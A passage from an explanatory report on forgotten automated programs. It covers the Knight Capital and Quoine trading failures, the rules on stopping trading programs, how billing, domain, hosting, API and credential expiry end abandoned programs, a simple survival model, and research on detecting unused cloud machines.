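Customers can also make deletion harder on purpose. AWS lets them protect a machine against accidental deletion, or lock a snapshot for a set period so that no user can delete it, whatever their permissions. If the project ends before the lock expires, the customer has to keep storing the snapshot even if someone remembers it and wants to delete it.

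Koomey and Taylor considered security a more important reason to act than money. A server that nobody uses probably lacks recent security updates, so an intruder could use it to get into the rest of the company's network. Their argument is plausible, but they gave no data on updates or break-ins. The risk also falls on the company as a whole, so an employee who keeps an old server has little more reason to worry about a break-in than about the bill.

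## Trading programs left running without supervision

A forgotten server usually costs its owner little more than the rent, but a program with permission to trade can lose everything in an account, and sometimes more, before anyone looks at it. In one of the two best-documented cases, a stockbroker kept disused code on its servers. In the other, several companies' programs traded with each other overnight while nobody was watching. Neither case involved an operator who had died or left.

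### Knight Capital's disused code

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker. In 2011 and 2012, its trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unintended trades and lost over $460 million on them. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

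The trades came from SMARS, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to stock exchanges to fill them. An old SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

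Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time. Before 2005 it would have sent ten small orders and stopped. After the change it would have kept sending orders after the tenth, because it no longer detected when the customer's order was complete. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing started Power Peg.

In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote code so that SMARS could handle orders from a new programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that told SMARS which function to run. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

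Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, some early orders for the new programme set off an error. From about 8:01, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Unlike the tide job's error messages, which went to a dead woman's mailbox, these went to people who could have acted on them, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and employees generally didn't read them as they arrived.

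When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during that time and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

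Senior employees saw the problem at the opening because unexplained trades were piling up in one of Knight's internal accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While SMARS kept trading, technicians looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

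Knight was present throughout and had abandoned only the code. At least some of its staff knew the code existed, since they had planned to delete it that week. Unused code is even easier to leave in place than an unused server, because it adds nothing to the bill and can sit on a machine used for other work.

Knight's employees had the power to disconnect SMARS from the market, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on this, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders.

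### Quoine v B2C2

In the middle of the night on 19 April 2017, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore bought ether on behalf of two of its customers at about 250 times the market price. Nobody on either side knew about the trades until the morning. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal described how the trades happened and decided whether they were binding.

Quoine owned the exchange and was its main market maker, meaning it continually offered both to buy and to sell so that others could find someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed orders based on prices it looked up on other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read those prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine received no warning because the alert setting was switched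 off.

Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. The exchange's software relied on those orders to value the positions of customers who had borrowed ether. Because so few were left, it wrongly flagged two borrowers, a trading firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as possibly unable to repay, and automatically began buying ether for them at the best price on offer.

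By then the best price came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the program to use if those orders ran out. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange's software didn't check whether the borrowers could afford this. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin, and the software spent about 3,000 on its behalf.

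B2C2's program did what Boonen had written it to do. The trouble began when the Quoter Program stopped without anyone noticing. Unlike with the tide job, other programs depended on the Quoter Program, and they kept trading without its orders.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said a completed order was irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably.

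To apply that law, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no human had taken part in the trades. Four of the five looked to the programmer. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so they reasoned that its behaviour reflected what Boonen had known and intended. They asked whether, when he wrote it, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2, and that he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The majority accepted this and upheld the contracts. They added that the buyers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, which was not a term of the contracts.

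The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the program. The majority also considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trade. Someone who discovers that their program is profiting from other people's mistakes, and leaves it on for that reason, can't rely on having written it innocently. This would probably make little difference to a forgotten program, because its operator has stopped learning about it. A court would have to rely on what the programmer knew when writing it, perhaps many years before.

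The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He thought the trader would obviously have seen a mistake, since B2C2 had recognised a breakdown as soon as it looked. Boonen had said that the fallback price was for extraordinary market events, and none had happened. Mance objected that the majority's test required a programmer to have known in advance that any trade at that price must be a mistake, which is very hard to prove.

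The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades, because both sides had chosen a way of trading that allowed no such review. Their rule also protects people who later buy the assets. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance accepted that such buyers could matter, but nobody had argued that their interests prevented a reversal in this case. His approach seems fairer on these facts, while the majority's is more predictable but may favour a programmer who gave little thought to what could go wrong.

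The majority's reasoning also depends on the program being deterministic. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

### Private traders' forgotten bots

Many private investors also use trading bots, but documented cases of a bot that kept trading after its owner forgot it, died or lost access are hard to find. The closest is an unverified complaint on the forum of the trading platform cTrader. *Ctrader bot ignores code and blown my account!* (Dennis1, 2025) describes a bot that ran on a cloud service and usually traded about once a fortnight. In December 2024 it made 1,166 trades in 40 minutes, and the trading costs wiped out the account.

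The owner had not forgotten this bot. By the time of an earlier post, *Bot appearts to have stopped following the code logic* (2025), about two weeks after the trades, the owner had restarted it on a practice account, where it behaved normally. A test against past prices for the same days produced no trades. The fault could have been in the platform or in the owner's code, and the platform provided no server records that would show which. The owner complained that neither the broker nor the platform's developer had replied meaningfully.

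This complaint suggests some reasons why such losses seldom become public. Knight's failure disrupted the stock market and led to a regulator's investigation, and the Quoine trades involved enough money to justify going to court. Dennis1 had only a small sum in the account and couldn't show what had happened. An owner who has died can't complain, and relatives who find a depleted account may assume the owner made bad investments. The broker has a list of the trades but usually no reason to publish it, whereas trades by a smart contract appear on a public blockchain.

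Slow losses are even harder to notice. Suppose a forgotten bot trades the entire balance of a $2,000 account once a day and breaks even apart from costs of 0.2 percent per trade. It never loses more than $4 in a day, and no single trade would look wrong to the broker, but after a year it has lost more than half the money.

Most forgotten trading bots probably stop eventually, when their money runs out or the key that gives them access to the exchange expires. A bot that trades with borrowed money can do more damage before then. Pulsar's account went far below zero in one night. Small losses are rarely reported, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence of how many of these bots there are.

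### Who must be able to stop a trading program

The United States already had a rule against runaway orders when Knight's program failed. That rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset financial limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Because the rule is meant to block bad orders before they reach the market, it doesn't mention a stop button.

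The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". According to SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker providing access may adjust these controls during the day. The broker can't hand them to a sister company that trades through it, but it may use an exchange's tools if it alone controls the settings. The rule covers shares and other securities but not ordinary futures contracts.

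Knight's was the first case the SEC brought under this rule, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate for 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. More than a decade later, *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, still lists firms without reasonable limits among FINRA examiners' findings. Some had raised a limit temporarily without making sure it went back down afterwards.

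The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) explicitly requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and to tell which program, trader or client sent each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* dates the current version of this requirement from January 2018. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any selection of them, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to everything.

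The firm's compliance staff must either be able to use the stop function themselves or be in constant contact with someone who can. While the firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor its programs, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm must plan for staff being unavailable, and regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people monitoring the programs.

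Cancelling unfilled orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because it doesn't reverse completed trades and a program that is still running can send new orders a moment later. Another part of the EU regulation fits Knight's failure better. It requires a firm's system to disable a program automatically after it has repeated a trading strategy a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. This would also help with a program that nobody is watching, since it would stay off until someone returned to it.

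Other companies can step in if the firm itself doesn't act. An EU broker that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own trading code must be able to cut them off. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion EU regulation copied in the British regulator's FCA Handbook, says the exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders too. This applies if the member can't cancel them itself and asks the exchange to do it, if there are mistaken duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

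A private investor has no compliance staff or risk team, but if the investor's bot trades American shares, its orders still have to pass through a broker's controls. Those controls would probably catch a sudden flood of duplicate orders like Knight's. They are much less likely to catch a forgotten bot that makes one small, normally priced trade a day, even if it loses money on every trade.

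## How abandoned programs usually stop

Most abandoned programs probably stop without anyone deciding to stop them in particular. A payment fails or a company closes a service, and the program stops along with everything else on that account or service. Companies usually send a warning, often weeks or months ahead, but it goes to the operator who abandoned the program.

### Unpaid bills

The first missed payment rarely stops a program by itself. AWS can suspend a customer's account at any time once a bill is overdue, and the customer then has 30 days to pay before AWS closes the account. If AWS suspends an account on 1 June and nobody pays, it closes the account on 1 July. The owner, or a relative with the login, then has until 31 July to pay and ask for it back. Closure becomes permanent after 60 days (30 August) according to AWS's help article on suspended accounts, but after 90 days (29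 September) according to its guide to closing an account. Once closure is permanent, AWS deletes almost everything in the account.

A customer's comment under the help article describes forgotten programs that ended this way. The customer had started several services to practice for an AWS exam, had to stop studying and forgot to shut them down. The bill went unpaid and AWS suspended the account. When the customer came back a few years later, they had also forgotten the login.

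Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has similar stages. According to *Azure subscription states*, a customer with an overdue bill can keep using the service as normal at first. Microsoft then issues a warning and takes the customer's machines offline. After that it disables the subscription for between one and 90 days, depending on the type of subscription, and then deletes it. Alibaba Cloud allows 15 days and then stops everything the customer is running.

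Google is vaguer about its deadlines. According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, when Google suspends a billing account, it stops every service in every project that uses the account and may permanently remove some of them after a "protracted period". Two unverified posts on Google's forum describe quite different experiences. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, elec2rak reported losing a virtual machine and almost ten years of data after paying about a month late. In *Billing Account Suspended*, another customer described an expired card, a debt of about $404 and a notice that allowed three business days before Google deleted the project.

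Paying the debt doesn't always restart the program. DigitalOcean customers have to restart their machines themselves, and Google Cloud customers may have to as well. AWS reactivates services automatically, usually within minutes, if the customer pays in full by credit card. A widower who settled his late wife's AWS bill might therefore restart a program he didn't know about.

A provider can also cut off an overdue account in stages. According to Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, the storage company leaves an overdue account fully working for 30 days, blocks uploads from day 31, cuts off all access from day 61 and schedules the account for deletion on day 90. An abandoned program that only read files from Wasabi would keep working a month longer than one that had to save files there.

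All these periods are short compared with the time that can pass before a payment fails. If an operator disappears at a random point in the life of a four-year bank card, the card has two years left on average. Payments may continue even after it expires, because Visa and Mastercard both have services that pass a replacement card's details to participating merchants. They end much sooner if the bank learns that the operator has died and closes the account.

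### Expired domain names

A program that people reach through the web usually also needs a domain name, such as example.org. Its operator rents the name from a company called a registrar, often a year at a time. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, sets minimum notice periods for most names, though not for those with country endings such as .uk.

Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, a registrar must remind the owner of a domain name to renew it about a month before it expires and again about a week before. If the owner hasn't renewed and the registrar hasn't deleted the name, the registrar must send a third reminder within five days after expiry. A registrar that keeps the name for eight days or more after expiry must also stop it from working for at least the last eight days in which the owner can renew, so an owner who missed the reminders may notice that the website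 is down. Once the registrar deletes the name, the owner usually has another 30 days to recover it.

According to DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference*, a domain name registered with the company stops working on the day it expires. The owner can then renew at the normal price for up to 29 days, though DNSimple doesn't guarantee this period. ICANN's 30-day recovery period follows, then five days in which nobody can get the name back, so it can take about nine weeks after expiry before anyone is free to register it.

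After a domain name expires, the program behind it may keep running with no visitors. If someone else registers the name, people who follow old links will reach whatever the new owner puts there. The operator may also not have received the expiry warnings, because an operator's email address often uses the same domain name and stops working with it. ICANN therefore recommends that registrars advise owners to provide a second email address.

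An absent owner can sometimes get more time before a domain name is deleted. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)* normally requires a registrar to delete a name within 45 days of the end of the registration agreement. It allows for extenuating circumstances, and cites ICANN's help for owners in areas hit by Hurricane Maria. But someone has to know that the owner is in trouble, which is unlikely with a hobbyist's bot.

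### Hosts that close

A host can stop a program even when no bill is overdue. Yapperbot stopped because its host replaced the system that started its jobs. In 2022 Heroku, a company that runs customers' programs on its own machines, stopped all the programs on its free plan.

Heroku announced the change that August and complained of the "extraordinary amount of effort" its staff spent on fraud and abuse of the free plans. On 28 November it began reducing every free program to zero running copies. Heroku had warned that scheduled jobs on the free plan would then fail, and that it would delete free databases in personal accounts. Operators could keep a small program running by switching to a paid plan, which started at $7 a month in the original announcement, but an abandoned program had nobody to make the switch.

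Heroku also deleted accounts that had been inactive for more than a year, along with any unpaid programs that belonged only to them. It had planned to start on 26 October but started on 4 November (Heroku, 2022). It emailed each account a warning that listed the programs it was about to delete. One of these emails, *Deletion of your data is pending unless you act now*, is still public because it went to a Google Groups mailing list. Other hosts popular with amateurs have since closed, including Glitch, which stopped hosting projects on 8 July 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

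The closure of botsin.space had more to do with one person's time and money. The site was a server on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers that exchange posts. In his closing announcement, its owner, Colin, wrote that its few thousand active accounts had produced about 32 million posts. The largest Mastodon server had over 2 million users and had produced only about 110 million.

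Muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024) describes the costs of running a Mastodon server. In the early years, the server ran for long stretches with little or no attention from Colin, its operator. Around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, monthly active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100, and monthly posts from just under a million to 3 million. Donations never covered the bills. By October 2024, a Mastodon upgrade had slowed the server so much that Colin saw no remedy except a lot of expensive hardware, and he preferred to spend his time on other things.

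Several people and organisations then offered to fund the server or take it over. Colin refused, partly because announcing the closure had made him realise how badly he wanted to stop. He also worried about privacy, since a new owner could have seen who ran the anonymous bots. At least one offer came from someone he knew to be malicious. Toolforge's committee deals with a similar problem by removing passwords before it hands a tool over, but Colin could hardly have removed his users' records and still handed over a working server.

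On 16 December 2024 he blocked new posts and left the old ones up. Bot owners could still log in and move to another server. In Mastodon's monthly engineering report, *Trunk & Tidbits, October 2024*, Piper and Chaput (2024) had advised them to open an account elsewhere before the closure and use Mastodon's transfer function to bring their followers.

Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025), in *New fediverse instance for my bots*, called moving his two bots to a new server "surprisingly difficult". The bots answered technical questions about the internet's addresses and routes. Many servers had closed to new members or had rules against bots. Some that accepted him had faults that nobody had noticed because no bot of that kind had used them. He finally put both bots on the server that hosted his own account.

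No one seems to have counted how many bots moved. A bot with an absent operator couldn't have moved, because someone had to open a new account and change the program's settings. Since botsin.space held the bots' accounts while the programs ran elsewhere, some abandoned programs may still be sending it posts that it rejects.

### Interfaces that close

Any program that depends on another company's service can stop when the company withdraws that service, and an AI agent can stop when the developer retires its model. Twitter made the best-known withdrawal affecting ordinary bots, and gave much less notice than Heroku did. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023) reported that late on 1 February 2023, Twitter announced free access to its API would end on 9 February.

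Twitter did not meet the deadline. Within days Musk promised that bots with "good content" could keep posting for free but could not read other people's posts, according to Fortune (2023). Twitter announced its new prices on 29 March, after weeks of delays and uncertainty, according to a letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that Nieman Lab reproduced. Some popular bots kept running until June, when Twitter cut off the programs behind them. One was @PossumEveryHour, which had announced in February that it would shut down but carried on after Musk's promise.

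Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the bots that Twitter's decision stopped. In *RIP Twitter bots*, Mendoza (2023) predicted a week before the original deadline that thousands would stop working. The withdrawal also disabled one of the main tools for studying the question, Botometer, a public service from Indiana University that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) reports that Botometer handled 79,621 checks in January 2023, or about 2,600 a day. The rate fell to about 520 a day by June and to zero by early July.

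The evidence from Reddit is better, though it concerns posts more than bots. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) found that new posts by bots rose sharply just before Reddit changed the terms of its API on 1 July 2023, then fell almost to zero. The fall was temporary, so it can't mean that nearly every bot that posted stopped for good. The number of active bots had been declining since early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access. Bots that moderated forums or did useful chores declined less than most. Their users may have complained when they broke, as Yapperbot's did, and some of their operators were probably still paying attention.

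### Credentials that expire

A host or an interface may close at any time, but many credentials are issued with an end date. One example is the web certificate, a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the site it asked for. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of new certificates in steps. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. It falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029.

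If an operator who renews certificates by hand disappears at a random time, the current certificate has on average half its life left. That was about 200 days under the old limit and will be about 24 days from 2029. When the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors and most other programs refuse to connect, but the program behind the site keeps running. The tide job would be unaffected because it only sends requests and needs no web certificate.

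The shorter limit could also help some abandoned sites last longer. Few people will want to renew a certificate by hand eight times a year, so more operators will schedule a job to do it, and that job can keep running after the operator has left. A site that renews its own certificates can stay reachable for as long as someone pays for its machine and domain name.

Many passwords and keys never expire. Yapperbot's login still worked more than three years after Naypta's last known activity. An expiry date limits the damage from a stolen key or a forgotten program, but it also makes work for operators who are still present, and a mistake may break a working program. Quoine's trading program failed after staff changed some passwords without updating the program to match. An operator who has had a similar failure has good reason to choose a key that never expires.

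### Rules about inactivity

Some companies delete or disable accounts and scheduled jobs that nobody seems to be using. Google announced in May 2023 that it would delete personal accounts after two years without use, starting no earlier than that December. GitHub, as in the tide example, disables scheduled jobs in a public repository after 60 days without activity in the repository. The effect on an abandoned program depends on whether the company checks for activity by a person or by a program.

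Microsoft says it treats an Azure subscription as unused after 12 months with no usage, activity or open support request. It then gives 30 days' notice, blocks the subscription and deletes it after another 90 days. The reason it gives is security, because an abandoned subscription can put the rest of a customer's account at risk. But a running virtual machine counts as usage even if its operator forgot it long ago, so the rule removes only idle subscriptions. Wikipedia's two-year rule has the same gap, since a bot's own edits keep it authorised.

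Google Cloud calls a project orphaned when it has no owner left, which can happen when Google deletes the accounts of everyone who owned it. Google marks an orphaned project for deletion at once and removes it about 30 days later, unless the project shows recent activity in its API logs, has a live app on Google's App Engine service or is linked to a billing account. A program can therefore keep running in a project that nobody can open, as long as someone's card still pays for it.

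GitHub's rule catches running programs that Microsoft's would miss, but it also stops jobs that people want. Even if a program needs no changes, its developer has to return every couple of months to keep its schedule going, or notice that it has stopped and turn it back on.

### Estimating how long a program lasts

A simple formula shows how these causes combine. Suppose an abandoned program can stop because a payment fails, because its host or an interface closes, or because a credential expires. Suppose also that each cause has a constant yearly rate, so that a program five years old is as likely to stop next month as a new one. If the causes are independent, the chance that the program is still running after t years is:

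S(t) = exp(−(sum of rates) × t)

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The chance of escaping one cause with rate r for t years is exp(−r × t). The program has to escape every cause, so the chances multiply, and multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

Nobody has measured the rates for abandoned programs, so these yearly rates are invented to show how the formula behaves: 0.3 for payment, 0.2 for hosts and interfaces, and 0.5 for credentials. With the credentials rate acting alone, 39 percent of programs would stop within a year, rather than half, because fewer are left to stop as the year goes on.

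| Years since the operator left | Still running, all causes | Still running, no credential expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With keys that never expire, the number of programs still running is less than double what it would otherwise be after one year, but almost 150 times as high after ten. If actual rates are anything like these, anyone who finds a program that has run unattended for a decade should expect its key to have no expiry date.

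Fixed deadlines don't fit the formula. Suppose every program in a group has a token with exactly one year left, and the other two rates stay the same. No token expires during the year, so 61 percent of the programs are still running on its last day. The next day none of them can use the service. The formula gives 37 percent at the deadline and 5 percent two years later, so it underestimates survival before the deadline and overestimates it afterward. Bank cards and web certificates cause the same problem, although in a large group with scattered expiry dates the sudden drops partly average out into a gradual decline.

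A bigger problem is that one event can stop many programs at once. Suppose 1,000 bots all use one social network, and the risk of its interface closing has a rate of 0.2 a year. If each bot faced that risk separately, about 181 would stop in the first year. But they all depend on the same decision, so there is an 82 percent chance that none stop and an 18 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still about 181, but no actual year would have that result. Twitter, for example, gave bots free access for years, then gave eight days' notice that it would end.

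One event can also remove several of the things that a single program needs. When AWS closes an account, the customer loses access to its machines, and after 30 days AWS deletes any domain names registered through AWS. If the machine and the domain name both depend on the same payment card, and the card fails at a rate of 0.3 per year, the program has a 74 percent chance of surviving the year. Counting them as separate risks, each with that rate, would underestimate the chance at 55 percent.

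The formula also assumes that every program faces the same rates. Suppose half of a group has a combined rate of 1 per year and the other half has a combined rate of 0.1. After three years, 5 percent of the first half and 74 percent of the second are still running, so about 94 percent of the survivors come from the low-rate half. The group is then losing programs much more slowly than it did at the start, even though no program's own rate has changed.

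### Programs that avoid these causes

A program on free hosting won't stop because a payment card fails. Yapperbot lasted as long as it did partly because Toolforge never charged Naypta, and some smart contracts don't need anyone to keep paying for them. But a host can shut down all the programs it runs for free with one decision, as Heroku did.

Prepayment can keep an abandoned program running until the money runs out. DigitalOcean draws first on a customer's PayPal prepayments, so $200 would keep a $4-a-month machine running for more than four years with no working card. An operator can register most domain names for up to ten years at a time. But if Google suspends a customer's cloud billing account, the customer's prepaid use of its Gemini AI models stops too, even if credit remains.

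Automatic renewal can keep a program running longer than any prepaid sum. Google Cloud charges a backup card when the main one fails, so if a woman dies and her own card stops working, a joint card she shared with her partner could take over the payments without anyone choosing to continue. Heroku's *What happens if I take no action on my inactive account?* said that the company's 2022 deletions would spare paid programs, even on inactive accounts, and only advised their owners to log in occasionally. In February 2026 Heroku shifted from adding features to maintaining its service, but it promised customers who pay by card that nothing would change for them. A program put on a paid plan years ago and then forgotten could still be running there.

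AWS's CloudTrail service records what happens in a customer's account and delivers the records to a place the customer has chosen. These deliveries can continue even after AWS has closed the account and deleted everything else in it, unless the customer deleted the delivery setting first. AWS defends this exception by calling CloudTrail a foundational security service.

An employer's account probably protects a forgotten program best. The finance department replaces the company card before it expires, and the charge for one old machine is a small part of a bill that covers hundreds. On Google Cloud, a project that belongs to an organisation never counts as orphaned, even if everyone who worked on it has left. If the program also has a key that never expires, hardly anything will stop it except the host or the company closing. If the combined rate of those closures were 0.05 a year, the program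 would have a 61 percent chance of still being on the company's bill after ten years.

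## Finding and removing workloads no one claims

A forgotten program on a company's account may keep running until someone finds it and decides to delete it. Low processor use is a poor sign that nobody needs a machine, though listing machines with nearly idle processors is the obvious way to search. Commercial tools still depend heavily on past usage. According to *CLOUDADV* (2026), Azure Advisor and AWS Compute Optimizer, which suggest savings to Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud customers, work from usage levels over a fixed period.

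### Busy machines that nobody uses

How busy a machine is doesn't reliably show whether anyone still needs it. Large companies install programs on every machine to make backups, scan for viruses and apply updates. *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues, 2016) points out that these programs can keep a machine quite busy after people stop using it. A standby machine may sit almost idle for years, but the company will badly need it when the main one fails.

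In *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs* (2016), Kim, Zeng and colleagues measured 200 virtual machines in a company data centre for five working days. About 80 percent used less than a tenth of their processor capacity, but inspecting individual machines showed that some of these were in use. A programmer slowly editing code, for example, needs very little processing power.

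They then asked the owners of 70 other machines which were in use, and compared the answers with 27 measurements, including processor use, memory use, logins and network connections. No measurement had a correlation above 0.5 with a machine being in use, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

Asking the owners is not fully reliable either. Shen and colleagues asked eight owners about 51 machines, and the owners at first got nine wrong, in eight cases by saying that an unused machine was in use. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that owners typically said they needed their servers, and calls some of this hoarding.

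### Tracing who depends on a machine

Shen and colleagues built Pleco, a tool that works out whether anyone still depends on a machine, directly or through other machines. The idea comes from the way many programming languages free memory, by discarding any item that nothing in use points to.

A small program on each machine collects logins, network traffic, log files and settings. Pleco uses application-specific rules to turn this information into a map of dependencies. For example, if a web server's settings contain the address of a database, Pleco draws a link from the server to the database. A single starting point on the map represents all human users and outside programs.

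Each link gets a score from 0 (inactive) to 3 (very probably active). A login yesterday scores high, while a connection that has been open but idle for over a week scores lower. Pleco then removes the links in rounds, starting with those that score 0. If a machine is unreachable from the starting point after the first round, Pleco marks it as unproductive with high confidence. It marks machines that become unreachable after it removes the links that score 1 as unproductive with medium confidence, and those that become unreachable after it removes the links that score 2 as unproductive with low confidence. It treats the rest as productive.

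Suppose users reach a web server through a link scoring 3, and the web server reaches a database through another link scoring 3. A test machine's only link to a user is an idle connection scoring 1. The web server and the database remain after every round, even if no person logs in to the database. The test machine is removed in the second round.

Pleco's rules can't cover every application, so it may miss a link and flag a machine that people need. As a check, it uses a decision tree, which sorts machines by a series of yes-or-no tests on their processor, network and disk use. Pleco raises its confidence in the flag by one level if the tree gives more than an 80 percent probability that the machine is unproductive, and lowers it by one level if the tree gives more than an 80 percent probability that the machine is active. When confidence is lowered, a low-confidence machine counts as productive.

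The test covered only 51 machines, all in IBM's research division, of which 18 were unproductive. Pleco flagged all 18, but also flagged seven machines that were in use. Only one of its seven high-confidence results was wrong, but seven results are too few to give a dependable error rate. The decision tree alone missed many unused machines because background programs kept them busy. Ordinary company machines run more of these programs than the research machines did, so usage data would probably be even less reliable there.

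### Working out what a machine is for

Kim and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Pleco, asked the owners of the 70 machines why the measurements predicted so little. They learned that normal use varies with the kind of machine. When they sorted the machines by purpose, they found much stronger correlations. For machines that analysed data, the number of network connections had a correlation of 0.97 with being in use. For machines that programmers worked on, the best measurement was hours logged in during the day, with a correlation of 0.91.

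They built these findings into a system called iCSI, described by Kim, Zeng and colleagues, in *iCSI* (2017). Every four hours, a script on each machine records its running programs, processor and memory use, logins and connections. iCSI then takes four steps:

1. It marks a machine as inactive straight away if the machine has not restarted in six months, nobody has logged in for three months, it has no outside connections, and it runs none of 25 types of program that people use for work. In the 70-machine sample, these rules caught only 5 to 7 percent of the inactive machines.
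2. It infers the purpose of each remaining machine from its running programs. A database suggests storage, but it could also belong to a website that someone is developing, so iCSI gives each possible purpose a weight.
3. It classifies the machine once for each possible purpose, using the measurements that matter for that purpose. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two groups. Each result is 1 for active or 0 for inactive, and iCSI treats a weighted average of 0.5 or less as inactive.
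4. It changes an inactive result to active if the machine is connected to an active one.

If a machine has a weight of 0.6 for storage and 0.4 for development, and looks active only as a storage machine, its average is 0.6 and iCSI treats it as active. If the weights were reversed, the average would be 0.4 and iCSI would treat the machine as inactive, unless the fourth step changed the result.

Kim and colleagues tested iCSI for four weeks on about 750 virtual machines at IBM, which had around 200 owners, and checked its results against the owners' answers. The 90 percent accuracy they reported is the share of in-use machines that iCSI identified correctly. Of the 278 machines it classified as inactive, 47, or about 17 percent, were in use. About 19 percent of the machines it classified as active, or roughly 90, were unused, so iCSI missed more than a quarter of the unused machines. Some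 of these errors may be the owners' rather than iCSI's, if the owners were as unreliable as those in Shen and colleagues' study.

The fourth step reduced the number of in-use machines that iCSI wrongly marked as inactive from 69 to 47. When Kim and colleagues ran Pleco on the same data, it wrongly marked 115. They estimated that iCSI could cut costs by 23 percent if every owner followed its recommendations to delete, suspend or shrink machines.

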